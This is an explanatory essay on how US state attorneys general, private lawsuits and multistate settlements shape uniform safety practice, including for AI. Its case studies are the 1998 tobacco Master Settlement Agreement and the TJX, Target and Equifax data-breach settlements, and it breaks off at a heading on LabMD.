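# Decentralized enforcement and AI safety practice: how state attorneys general, private lawsuits and settlements shape common standards

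## How safety law is enforced in the United States and when practice becomes uniform

Decentralized enforcement relies on lawsuits by many separate parties, mostly under state law, rather than on one regulator with one rulebook. The United States has long enforced consumer protection law and much of product safety law this way. It now regulates artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, largely by default. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so state officials and private lawyers use statutes and court-made doctrines that are older than the technology.

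The most prominent of these enforcers are the attorneys general (AGs), the chief legal officers of their states, who can sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. The fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories each have one, and none of them answers to the others. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Benesch, describes AGs as the main AI enforcers, ahead of federal agencies. It cites a 2024 investigation in which Texas used its ordinary deceptive-trade-practices act against a healthcare company over claims about a generative AI product. Since then, the AGs of Massachusetts and Connecticut have published guidance stating that their existing consumer protection and civil rights laws already cover AI. The White House has pushed to override state laws written specifically for AI.

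Dozens of enforcers apply safety law in the United States, and they need not agree. Whether they can produce a roughly common safety practice depends on who they are, how their cases end, and how much it costs a company to treat states differently.

### Who can sue, and for what

AGs usually rely on UDAP statutes, state laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices. They can apply these laws to safety problems by alleging that a company was not honest about the danger. In 2013, 30 AGs settled with Toyota over cars that accelerated without warning, alleging that the company had failed to inform regulators or warn buyers. The settlement went well beyond disclosure, barring Toyota from reselling vehicles with safety defects and requiring it to change how it monitored its certified used cars (Stempson, 2018, *Consumer Protection*).

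States have a fairly light burden of proof. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, compared every state's statute for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, and found only three (Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming) where the state had to prove in all or many cases that the company acted knowingly or intentionally. Every state could ask a court for an injunction and for restitution to consumers. All but Rhode Island could also seek civil penalties for a first violation, with maximums from $1,000 in Pennsylvania to $50,000 in Illinois, where the top figure required intent to defraud. The maximum matters less than what a court counts as one violation. If it counts each affected consumer, a $1,000 penalty on a product with a million users in the state comes to $1 billion. A judge may never order that much, but a company has to negotiate with that possibility in mind.

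Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds two more reasons why these statutes suit AI cases: the state often need not prove that any individual suffered damages, and companies find it hard to move the cases into federal court. By Carter's count, however, seven of the statutes had no broad ban on unfairness and prohibited only deception or listed practices. That gap matters for AI because a system can hurt people without anyone having made a false claim about it. New York closed a similar gap in February 2026 with its FAIR Act. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) explains that the act lets the AG pursue unfair and abusive conduct as well as deceptive conduct. AGs can also sue outside the UDAP statutes, for instance over a public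 nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. A state can ask a court to stop and repair the nuisance.

Most of the money for this work comes from taxpayers and, in some offices, from settlements with earlier defendants. The offices are small. Stempson put their consumer protection staffs at between two and 45 people. Some states therefore hire outside lawyers for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the case brings in. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Unfair Practices or Unfair Enforcement?* (2020) objects that these lawyers often talk states into the suits, and that the penalties bear little relation to the harm. The institute is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and speaks for likely defendants, but its concern about who chooses the targets is fair.

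Individuals can sue under a statute if it contains a private right of action, a provision that lets injured or affected people bring their own case. Every state's UDAP statute has one for at least some violations, but individuals face higher hurdles than states do. Carter counted 22 states that accept only a loss of money or property as an injury, which excludes people whose complaint is verbal abuse or an invasion of privacy. Some states require consumers to prove that they relied on the deceptive statement. Seven, including New York, require proof that the practice affects the public at large. Ten bar class actions for these claims in their courts, so people with the same small grievance would each have to file their own lawsuit.

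An individual consumer can usually win only a modest sum. In Colorado, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a consumer may recover actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, and triple the losses for bad-faith conduct. Other laws provide statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that the company owes without proof of the plaintiff's loss. These sums grow quickly where class actions are possible, since $500 owed to each of 200,000 people is $100 million. Lawyers' fees also affect whether a suit is worthwhile. Most states let a court make the losing company pay the consumer's lawyer, but in 2018 Arizona, Delaware and three others did not, and in Florida and Alaska a consumer who lost in good faith could have to pay part or all of the company's fees.

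Mass-tort plaintiffs are people who say the same product injured them. They sue under tort law, the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs, so they don't need a consumer statute. They typically claim negligence. The plaintiff must show that the company fell below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company, and that this failure caused the injury. Causation is often harder to prove, since each person has to show that the product did the damage and not something else in their life. Those who succeed can win compensation for medical costs, lost income and suffering, and sometimes punitive damages. Their lawyers generally advance the costs and take a percentage of any award or settlement, so they look for grave injuries, many victims and a defendant with money.

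Juries decide the standard of care after the fact, partly by looking at what comparable companies do. They can therefore hold a company to a precaution that most of its industry has adopted. This is one way separate lawsuits may make practice more uniform across an industry without any rule requiring it.

### From a subpoena to a settlement

A state's case tends to begin out of public view. Prompted by complaints or a news story, the attorney general's office sends the company a civil investigative demand, a subpoena that doesn't require a lawsuit and can compel documents, written answers and sworn statements. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* points out that most civil litigants have no comparable power. A private plaintiff normally has to file a complaint and defeat the company's attempts to have it dismissed before discovery, when each side must hand over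 evidence.

If the conduct crosses state lines, other AGs may join in a multistate action, in which two or more AGs jointly investigate or sue the same company. A few lead states and an executive committee do most of the work. States join voluntarily. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* reports that AGs and senior staff at a conference stressed that any state can leave at any time, and conceded that multistate actions are slow, partly because the states disagree among themselves.

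Private suits often follow soon after the investigation. When many are pending in federal courts around the country, a panel of seven judges can order multidistrict litigation (MDL), the transfer of similar federal lawsuits to one judge for pretrial proceedings. MDLs now hold well over half of all federal civil cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule on Multidistrict Litigation's First Steps Goes Into Effect* (2025). Under *28 U.S.C. § 1407*, the panel must return each transferred case to its original court for trial unless the case ends first, as nearly all do. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* (2025) shows that the panel has returned 17,678 cases since 1968, out of about 1.1 million closed.

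So the main contest takes place before the MDL judge. A federal rule adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) and in force since December 2025 calls for that judge to hold an early planning conference. Beforehand, the lawyers report on who should lead the plaintiffs' side and how those leaders should be paid, when the parties will exchange the facts behind their claims, and how to coordinate with related suits in other courts. Coordination is needed because an MDL gathers only federal cases, while most AGs sue in their own state's courts.

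Before serious bargaining starts, the judge and the lawyers usually pick a handful of representative cases, called bellwethers, for test trials. A verdict in one of them does not bind the other plaintiffs, but it helps both sides see how a jury reacts to the company's internal documents and estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

Most disputes then settle. The company pays, and in return the plaintiffs give up listed claims in a clause called a release. States usually also want injunctive terms, the parts of a settlement or order that govern the company's conduct. A state that signs early may ask for a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause, a promise that it will receive any better terms later given to someone else. MFN clauses make separate settlements more alike.

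The legal form of an agreement affects how enforceable its terms are. Some AGs accept an assurance of voluntary compliance, a signed promise without a lawsuit, and a later breach typically counts as initial proof that the company broke the consumer law. A consent judgment is stronger because it is a settlement entered as a court order, and a judge can punish a breach as contempt. Even a settlement with every state is seldom a single document. Stempson explains that each state files its own settlement in its own court unless a federal agency takes part or there is some other reason to be in federal court. Dozens of judges can therefore interpret the terms, even if the wording is identical.

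In the cases over surgical mesh for women, compensation for injuries came mostly from private lawsuits, while state attorneys general set rules for company conduct. Tens of thousands of patients sued the manufacturer Boston Scientific over their injuries, many of them in a federal multidistrict litigation. Separately, 48 attorneys general settled with the company for $188.6 million in 2021. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Settlements Database*, their agreement restricted what the company could claim about the product and required it to tell doctors about serious complications when it trained them.

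### What it can add up to

*Common national practice* means that companies behave the same way in every state although no national law requires it. Good evidence of it would be that people in states that never sued get the same product as people in states that did. Even better evidence would be that competitors whom nobody sued adopt the same precautions. A NAAG history of multistate actions describes an early example. Around 1990 a group of AGs challenged health claims in food advertising, and McDonald's, Nabisco, Kellogg and others signed settlements, some with one state and some with several, in which they agreed to change their advertising nationwide. A national advertising campaign is awkward to run differently in nine states, which probably helped.

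State attorneys general have also tried to write common rules directly. In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) issued guidelines for airline advertising, covering fares and frequent-flyer programs. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court barred states from using the guidelines against fare advertisements. It held that federal law preempted, or displaced, state law on this point because Congress had barred states from regulating fares when it deregulated the airlines.

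*Conflicting compliance demands* arise when separate enforcers ask for different or unclear things and practice stays uneven. Signs of this would include products that differ from state to state, courts that read near-identical statutes differently, and companies that cannot find out what an enforcer would accept. At the end of 2022, when several AGs had quit NAAG, the law firm Kelley Drye warned that a split among the states could lead to competing definitions of adequate data security and of "dark patterns" (interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make). Kelley Drye, which advises companies, was making a forecast and did not identify any company already caught between two definitions.

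*Settlement-driven rules* is the outcome in which the rules companies follow are terms that defendants negotiated with plaintiffs. In that case, a company's practice should be traceable to a particular clause, including its exceptions and expiry date, and rivals or legislators may have borrowed the wording. NAAG says that a 2002 settlement of nearly $500 million with the lender Household Finance helped set new standards for subprime mortgages by limiting prepayment penalties and origination fees. But NAAG is praising its own members' work, and subprime lending ended in a financial crisis a few years later. A clause can bind the company that signed it without changing much in the rest of the market.

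These outcomes overlap. In the food cases, settlements determined the content of a national practice. Settlement terms can also restrict conduct closely without having any national effect. In 2021 Colorado and Wyoming settled with the organizers of a misleading magazine-subscription mailing that had targeted people across the country. The settlement, which is in NAAG's database, bars the organizers from the magazine-subscription business in those two states and from sending the mailers to people who live there, but it does not protect people in other states.

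### When one version is cheaper than two

A company that operates in every state can behave the same way in all of them even if their laws differ, because it may be cheaper to give everyone the version of its product that satisfies the strictest state.

Suppose a company has N users, and the strict version costs an extra c per user. A share q of the users live in strict states. Keeping a second, laxer version for everybody else has a fixed cost F, which covers the engineers and testers who maintain it, a reliable way of telling where each user is, and lawyers to track the differences. Giving everyone the strict version costs cN. Running two versions costs cqN + F. The single version is therefore cheaper when

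cN(1 − q) < F.

Suppose a company has 100 million users, 40 percent of them in strict states, and following the strict rule costs an extra ten cents per user. Extending the rule to the other 60 percent would cost $0.10 × 100 million × 0.6, or $6 million. If maintaining a separate version would cost more than that, the company saves money by applying the strict rule nationwide.

The threshold falls as more states become strict, to $2 million at q = 0.8, so each state that joins makes uniformity more attractive. A larger user base raises it, to $60 million with a billion users and the other figures unchanged, so a very large company has more reason than a small one to run two versions. The cost per user, which includes lost revenue, matters most. A safety filter that engineers have already built costs little to switch on for one more person. By contrast, a daily time limit for teenagers reduces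 advertising income from every teenager it reaches, so a company has a motive to apply it only in the states that require it. Enforcement should therefore spread cheap precautions more readily than those that reduce use of the product.

As the model would predict, Benesch advises companies to build AI governance that can withstand scrutiny in every state and not to rely on state-by-state approaches. This advice doesn't show whether its clients follow it.

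The arithmetic assumes that the strict version satisfies everyone, so it fails if the rules contradict each other. If one state ordered chatbot companies to keep minors' conversations for a year so that investigators could read them, and another ordered deletion after thirty days, no single version could comply with both. A company would have to pay for two versions or leave one of the states.

It also fails if the rules are too vague to build to. An engineer can implement a thirty-day limit, but "Do not act unfairly" gives no specification and hence no c to put into the formula. By Carter's count, only about half the states let an agency issue rules that specify which practices are unfair or deceptive. In the others, companies learn the meaning case by case, and a cautious firm and a bold one can read the same statute and ship quite different products.

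Uniform compliance does not remove all liability. The model assumes that a company adopting the strict version will be left alone, but a company can follow the strictest statute in all fifty states and still face a negligence suit from an injured user. Courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defense. A legislature can change that with a safe harbor, a provision that protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard. Without one, the strict version gives less protection than it seems to, and a company may reasonably prefer to keep the laxer product and pay claimants to release their claims as they come in.

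## The 1998 tobacco settlement

The largest settlement that state attorneys general have ever won began with a lawsuit by Mississippi. In May 1994 the state sued the big cigarette companies in its own courts to recover what it had spent on sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Smokers had sued for decades with almost no success, partly because juries held them responsible for their own habit. That defense was weaker against a state, which was not responsible for the smoking and could calculate what it had spent.

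Minnesota followed in August, suing jointly with its largest private insurer. It added consumer fraud and antitrust claims, alleging that the companies had conspired to suppress research and keep safer cigarettes off the market. Forty states had sued by the summer of 1997, according to *Tobacco* (Hering 2018), a handbook chapter by the head of NAAG's tobacco center. Some invoked the federal racketeering statute, and Florida and Massachusetts relied on laws they had passed to support their suits.

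The companies wanted to end all tobacco litigation, but AGs could release only their states' claims, not those of individual smokers. So the companies' June 1997 deal with the states took the form of a bill for Congress. The companies would have paid about $368 billion over 25 years. In return, the law would have barred class actions, ruled out punitive damages for past conduct and capped total payouts to individuals at $5 billion a year. In Congress, the price rose to $516 billion and the bill lost its protection from lawsuits, which left the industry little reason to support it. The bill failed in 1998.

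Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had meanwhile settled separately for about $40 billion in total. The first three had most-favored-nation clauses, so their payments rose when Minnesota got better terms. The other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard on November 23, 1998. The agreement kept much of the failed bill's public health content but gave the companies a narrower release. The states gave up their claims over past conduct and their future claims for money over the use of tobacco. Individuals could still sue, alone or in class actions (Public Health Law Center, *The Master Settlement Agreement*, 2019).

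### What the companies agreed to

The companies owe the states money every year with no end date, including at least $206 billion in the first 25 years. The *Master Settlement Agreement* sets a yearly base amount that rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2018 and stays at that level. An inflation adjustment raises the payments by at least 3 percent a year, and falling cigarette sales reduce them. Each of the four companies pays according to its share of their combined shipments in the previous year. Although the payments are compensation for past harm, they work like a tax on current sales because a company that sells more owes more.

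The marketing rules are specific, and most have exceptions that show where the bargaining stopped.

| The companies may not | But they may |
|---|---|
| Use cartoons such as Joe Camel in advertising or packaging | Keep drawings already in their logos or on their packs in July 1998 |
| Advertise on billboards, on public transport or in stadiums | Put up signs of up to 14 square feet outside shops, and advertise inside them |
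| Sponsor concerts, team sports or events with a large young audience under a brand name | Run one other brand-name sponsorship a year |
| Give out free samples in public | Do so in adult-only facilities |
| Pay for their products to appear in films, television or video games | Do so in media shown only to adults |

They also may not target anyone under 18, a much vaguer rule. Magazine advertising and price discounts stayed legal.

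The settlement dissolved three industry bodies: the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. It also created a charity, now called the Truth Initiative, to run anti-smoking campaigns. The tobacco companies gave the charity $25 million a year for ten years and another $1.45 billion for advertising and education. They also had to post the internal documents from the lawsuits online, where researchers can still read them in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco.

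As usual, each state filed the settlement in its own court, and the judges soon disagreed about how to interpret it. Reynolds sponsored a series of NASCAR races that ran from February to November. The settlement allowed outdoor advertising at a sponsored event from 90 days before the first event until 10 days after the last, and Reynolds argued that this covered the whole season at every track. Hering reports that courts in California and Arizona applied the period to each race separately, while a New York court agreed with Reynolds. The settlement instructed the AGs to coordinate through NAAG when courts disagreed, but this did not prevent the split.

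### How it reached companies that nobody had sued

A settlement binds only those who sign it. The original signatories sold about 98 percent of American cigarettes, but a small maker that stayed out could advertise without the settlement's limits, avoid its payments and charge less. If smokers switched to these cheaper brands, the signatories would lose sales and the states would lose settlement money. The remedy combined several financial incentives.

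Signatories to the settlement may be able to cut their payments to the states if three conditions are met. Their combined market share must fall more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, the early signatories' shipments must be below their 1997 level, and a firm of economists must find that the agreement contributed significantly to the loss of market share. In *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute*, the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids expected the shipment condition to be met every year as smoking declined.

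A state can escape the cut by passing a model law, attached to the agreement, and diligently enforcing it. The signatories promised to support the law in every legislature as long as it was unaltered. The law requires any other cigarette maker to either join the agreement or deposit money in escrow, an account that a bank holds on set conditions. Under the Kentucky Attorney General's *Tobacco NPM Escrow Agreement*, the deposit from 2007 on is about 1.9 cents per cigarette, or 38 cents a pack, before inflation. The company collects the interest, and it gets the deposit back after 25 years unless a state has won or settled a health-cost suit against it by then. Under the Maryland Code, the law's purpose is to stop companies outside the agreement from using a cost advantage to make large short-term profits before anyone can hold them liable.

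In an example with invented figures, the signatories' market share falls from 99 percent in 1997 to 92 percent. Two of those seven points are forgiven, so the counted loss is 5 points. Each counted point cuts payments by 3 percent (the rate changes once the counted loss passes 16⅔ points), so the cut is 15 percent. If the companies owe $8 billion that year, they save $1.2 billion.

States that enforced the escrow law lose nothing, and their portion of the cut moves to the states that did not. Say the non-enforcing states are entitled to 40 percent of the money, or $3.2 billion. They absorb the entire $1.2 billion and lose 37.5 percent of their payments. If they are entitled to only 10 percent, or $800 million, the cut exceeds everything due to them and they receive nothing. In general, for a cut of a and non-enforcing states with a combined share s, each of those states loses

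a / s

of its payment, up to the whole of it. The penalty for holding out therefore grows as other states comply, which helps explain why the law spread so widely. The threat was real but slow. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states had not diligently enforced their laws in 2003.

The first version of the law had a loophole that let a company recover any deposit above the state's share of what the company would have paid nationally as a signatory. Hering gives the example of a company that sold virtually all its cigarettes in Missouri. Because Missouri receives just over 2 percent of the settlement money, the company could get back almost 98 percent of its deposit. All but one state have since amended the law. States also had trouble collecting from foreign manufacturers, so they passed further laws that allow only approved brands to carry the tax stamp required for legal sale.

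Small cigarette makers also had a reason to sign quickly. Those that joined within 60 days could sell up to their 1998 market share, or 125 percent of their 1997 share if that was higher, without making settlement payments. Companies that joined later got no such allowance and owed back payments. General Tobacco, once the fifth-largest American cigarette company, joined almost six years late, could not keep up with its back payments and stopped production in 2010. According to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*, more than 45 companies eventually joined.

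The escrow law makes staying out of the settlement expensive enough that most firms prefer to sign, which binds them to its marketing rules. The agreement does not stop a company that stays out and pays its deposits from using cartoons in its advertisements. The settlement depended on legislatures passing statutes, a step few settlements include, although Meta also sought clauses to bind its rivals in its 2026 settlement with the states.

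### Prices, smoking and advertising

The leading cigarette companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack when the states signed. Newswise's *Tobacco's Big Four Still Smokin' Despite Huge Penalty* reports that an economist at Middle Tennessee State University noticed that the companies remained very profitable and began to suspect that smokers were paying the penalty. This is plausible because the payments were tied to current sales, which raised the cost of each additional pack for all the main competitors at once. A fixed fine for past conduct would not have had that effect.

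Higher prices also discourage smoking, especially among the young. Between the peak of 1996–97 and about 2018, the share of students who had smoked in the past month fell by 91 percent in eighth grade, 84 percent in tenth and 74 percent in twelfth, according to survey figures Hering cites. Adult smoking fell from about 24 percent in 1998 to under 12 percent in 2022, according to federal surveys.

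It is hard to establish how much of this the agreement caused. Youth smoking had peaked before the agreement was signed, and states and cities were also raising taxes and banning smoking indoors. Nearly the whole country came under similar terms at about the same time, so there is no good group of unaffected states to compare. The agreement defines a cigarette as a product containing tobacco, so it did not cover the nicotine-liquid e-cigarettes that many teenagers later took up.

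Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003, according to Federal Trade Commission reports. Most of the 2003 total went to price discounts, which the agreement allowed and which partly offset the agreement's effect on prices. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Significant Tobacco Tax Increases Reduce Tobacco Use, Despite Price Discounts and Promotions* (2026) argues that discounts undermine small tax increases.

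The settlement's ban on targeting young people was vague, and its meaning for magazine advertising had to be litigated, whereas the billboard ban needed no such litigation. King and Siegel (2001), in *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines*, found that spending on advertisements for the brands most popular with teenagers, in magazines with many young readers, was $58.5 million in 1998 and $59.6 million in 2000. They estimated that in 2000 advertisements for these brands reached more than 80 percent of American young people, an average of 17 times each. California then sued Reynolds. In 2004 an appeals court held that "targeting" required intent, but found intent because the company knew that its advertisements reached teenagers as much as young adults. The court struck down a penalty that the trial judge had based on national rather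 than Californian spending. Reynolds later accepted specific limits on its magazine advertising in a settlement.

The states allocated only 3.5 percent of the settlement money to tobacco control between 2000 and 2005, and about 23 percent to covering budget shortfalls, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tobacco Settlement* (2007). In January 2026 the American Lung Association gave New York an F for its prevention programs, although the state takes in more than $1 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes (Colangelo, 2026, *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*). The AGs had left the spending to legislatures because doing much more to direct it could have set off a separation-of-powers dispute and might have required legislative approval of the whole deal, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement*.

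### A cartel or an unapproved compact?

Wholesalers, small manufacturers and others challenged the agreement in court almost immediately. Many argued that it was a state-backed cartel, since competitors had agreed on terms that raised their costs together and penalized newcomers. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), the companies invoked state action immunity, which protects anticompetitive conduct that a state adopts as its own policy and actively supervises. A federal appeals court rejected that defense because the states did not supervise what the companies did once the agreement was in force. The companies still won under a separate doctrine that protects people who petition the government, because the court considered negotiating a settlement with states a form of petitioning.

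Other appeals courts did grant state action immunity, and in 2003 the *Bedell* court expressed doubt about having refused it. Opponents also argued that federal antitrust law preempted the escrow statutes. To win on that argument, they had to show that the statutes mandated or authorized illegal conduct in every case, and no court agreed that the statutes did so. By Hering's account, the states had won every decided challenge. His employer, NAAG, was a defendant in some of these cases, but the case list supports his account.

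The antitrust rulings mostly concern immunity, so they don't show that the agreement left competition unharmed. They also depend on the states' involvement, because four rivals who privately agreed on a formula that made gaining market share more expensive would be in serious legal trouble.

Opponents also challenged the settlement under the Constitution's Compact Clause, which forbids states to make agreements with one another without the consent of Congress. Congress had never approved the settlement. The Supreme Court has long applied the clause only to agreements that increase state power at the expense of federal power, though its literal wording would cover much routine cooperation between states. In *Star Scientific v. Beales* (2002), an appeals court held that the tobacco agreement did not increase state power in this way. Acting together had strengthened the states' bargaining position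 against the companies, but it gave them no power that each lacked on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The same reasoning protects ordinary multistate settlements, at least when each state could have sued and settled alone.

### States with a stake in cigarette sales

Critics complain that the agreement made the states financially dependent on the product they had sued over, and the payments do depend on cigarette sales. At a 1999 hearing in the North Dakota Legislature, a lawmaker asked whether the money would stop if virtually everyone quit smoking. The state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, said it would, because payments fall as cigarette shipments fall.

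Many governments then spent the money early by selling bonds that future payments would repay. Washington State sold 29.2 percent of its settlement income to the Tobacco Settlement Authority for this purpose. In June 2026, Nassau County in New York missed a principal payment, the first default on tobacco bonds, according to Lerner (2026), in *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment*. The market analyst Lipton (2026), in *Why tobacco bond investors must look beyond headline default risk*, thinks more isolated failures are possible but does not expect a general collapse.

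The clearest evidence on whether dependence on the payments changed how states behaved dates from 2003. An Illinois judge had ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a class-action verdict. The company warned that it might miss its payment to the states, and dozens of attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond. In effect, they were helping Philip Morris, which they had once sued, in a case brought by smokers. The escrow laws also give each state a reason to protect the signatories' market share against cheaper brands.

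Still, states taxed cigarettes long before 1998 and kept raising those taxes afterward, at some cost to their settlement income. Their AGs also continued to sue, and Vermont won an $8.3 million penalty from Reynolds over health claims for its Eclipse cigarettes. In November 2026 a Maryland court ruled that the companies could not reduce the state's payments to cover anything they might owe Baltimore in a separate environmental lawsuit (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds*). The opposite ruling would have given the state a reason to discourage Baltimore from suing.

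### A federal regulator arrives

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the authority. Congress granted that authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Manufacturers now need the FDA's permission to launch new products, and the agency can set product standards, but it may not ban cigarettes outright or require them to contain no nicotine.

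Some federal rules extended restrictions that states had already won in settlements. In 2006, Reynolds settled with about forty states and agreed to limit candy-like and alcoholic names for flavored cigarettes. The 2009 act banned all flavored cigarettes except menthol, for every manufacturer. A 2010 FDA rule prohibited all brand-name sponsorship of sporting and cultural events, including the one a year that the 1998 settlement had allowed. Federal law now preempts most state rules on product standards and labels, while states keep control over taxes and sales.

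The settlement remains in force alongside the federal rules, and its payments and marketing restrictions have no expiry date. The federal rules can change with the administration. The FDA eased its tobacco standards in 2026, according to *Trump bought tobacco stocks as FDA eased standards* (Tahir, 2026).

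## Multistate data breach settlements

Congress eventually put cigarettes under federal regulation, but it has never passed a general law on data security. Federal rules cover some industries, such as finance and health care. For most other companies, the rules come from state law and settlements.

States first responded to data breaches with notification laws. Since 2003 California has required companies to tell residents when someone steals their unencrypted personal data. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to identity thieves, wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only victims it had a legal duty to tell. Attorneys general in other states protested, and the company wrote to roughly 110,000 more people nationwide. Most states passed notification laws over the next few years, and Alabama became the last in 2018. The laws still differ on which data they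 cover, how quickly a company must notify people and whether it must do so when harm is unlikely.

Notification laws apply only after a breach, and a company's main duty before one is to keep data "reasonably" secure. Roughly half the states require this by statute. Elsewhere, AGs use their UDAP statutes, arguing that a company deceived customers by promising protection it did not provide, or that careless security is itself unfair. Few of these laws explain what is reasonable, though Massachusetts has had detailed regulations since 2010. In most states, the AGs' settlements are the closest thing to an explanation.

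### TJX, Target and Equifax

In 2005 and 2006, thieves stole card data from TJX, the owner of the discount clothing chain T.J. Maxx. In November 2013, attackers got into Target's systems with credentials stolen from one of its vendors and took the details of about 41 million payment cards (Connecticut Attorney General, *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach*, 2017). The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed about 147 million people. Equifax had known of a critical flaw in its software but had not fully patched it, and the attackers went unnoticed for 76 days (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *50 Attorneys General Secure $600 Million from Equifax*).

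The TJX, Target and Equifax breaches each led to a multistate settlement. The TJX terms below come from the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Assurance* and a lawyers' summary, InfoLawGroup's *TJX Settles with State Attorneys General for $9.75 Million* (2009). The Target terms come from the Connecticut Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, and the Equifax terms come from the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Consent Decree* (2019).

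| | TJX (2009) | Target (2017) | Equifax (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | 41 | 48 | 50 |
| Money | $9.75 million to the states | $18.5 million to the states | $175 million to the states and $300–425 million for consumers |
| Some of the named measures | Replace weak wireless encryption; stop storing full magnetic-stripe data | Wall off card systems from the rest of the network; phase in two-factor login; follow the card industry's security standard | Within 48 hours, install a critical patch, take the application offline or add a substitute safeguard; scan all systems weekly |
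| Outside assessment | Within 180 days, then every two years | Once, within a year | One at the start, then every two years |
| Duration | 20 years | Five years for most technical terms | Seven years |

The named measures mostly respond to the breach that had just happened. Target had to control its vendors' accounts, and Equifax had to appoint a "Patch Supervisor." This is sensible, but it protects best against an attack that has already succeeded once. In the TJX agreement, both sides recognized that the listed controls could become obsolete, and TJX did not concede that those controls alone would be reasonable in the future.

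The payments were small relative to the number of people affected. Target paid the states about 45 cents per stolen card, and Equifax paid them about $1.20 per person. Equifax's consumer fund was larger, but private plaintiffs in the multidistrict litigation were also seeking that compensation, and the decree let Equifax meet the obligation through its settlement with them.

Equifax could easily have faced conflicting demands. Eight state financial regulators had already imposed an order in June 2018 requiring progress reports and independent testing (Los Angeles Times (2018)). Two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were also settling with the company. The enforcers avoided much of the duplication by letting Equifax send California's AG the assessment it prepared for the federal agencies, which California could pass to other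 states on request.

Massachusetts and Indiana stayed out of the group. Massachusetts obtained about $18 million and its own judgment, partly under the state's data security law (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, *Final Judgment by Consent*). Indiana got $19.5 million, more than five times the average share of the AGs who settled together. A state can apparently do well alone, at least when most of the others have already settled.

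Security terms spread across state lines more easily than most other settlement terms because a company usually runs one network. Alabama, Wisconsin and Wyoming did not sign the Target settlement, but their residents' cards passed through the same systems as everyone else's. Under the earlier cost model, a separate, less secure network for three states would be expensive to maintain and save almost nothing.

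New Mexico and South Dakota had no breach notification law in force, so Target also promised in its settlement to notify their residents of future breaches unless it reasonably judged harm unlikely. If either state passed such a law, that law would replace the promise.

### A clause from banking law

Much of the settlements' general wording is older than any of these breaches. In 1999 Congress told financial regulators to set standards for "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" for customer records. The FTC did so in its 2002 Safeguards Rule, which required each financial company under its jurisdiction to run a security program suited to the company's size, complexity and activities and the sensitivity of its customers' data (FTC).

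The Safeguards Rule did not apply to ordinary shops, so the FTC's first data security cases against companies outside the rule concerned broken promises, such as misleading privacy policies. In 2005, the FTC began to argue that unreasonable security was unfair whatever the company had promised, according to CDT (2017), a brief by the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology. One early target was BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores. *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005) required a security program in nearly the same words as the Safeguards Rule and added an outside assessment every two years for twenty years.

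The AGs copied the BJ's terms into the TJX agreement almost word for word, including the list of risks to consider, from employee training to "attacks, intrusions, or other systems failures." They also added specific controls, which the FTC's order against TJX lacked. The test of size, activities and sensitivity appears again in the Target and Equifax settlements. In 2021, 41 AGs settled with AMCA, a medical debt collector, on terms that also required a security program, a qualified security chief and an outside assessor. Because AMCA was in poor financial condition, the states suspended the $21 million payment, which AMCA would owe only if it broke the terms (NAAG).

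The BJ's and TJX settlements required assessors to certify that the company's security program was working effectively. The later Target and Equifax settlements required them only to report how far the safeguards were appropriate and met the settlement's requirements. That is a weaker assurance, though perhaps a more honest one, since an assessor can report a partial failure without refusing certification.

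A standard that regulators wrote for financial companies thus came to apply to clothing stores, with no new statute or rule. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's settlements work much like judge-made law, because the agency keeps them fairly consistent and lawyers study them as precedents. Danielle Citron, in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), described AGs as privacy policymakers in their own right, who act through settlements, guidance and informal talks with companies. The comparison with judge-made law is imperfect because no judge decides whether the enforcer's legal theory was right when defendants settle.

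### LabMD refuses to settle

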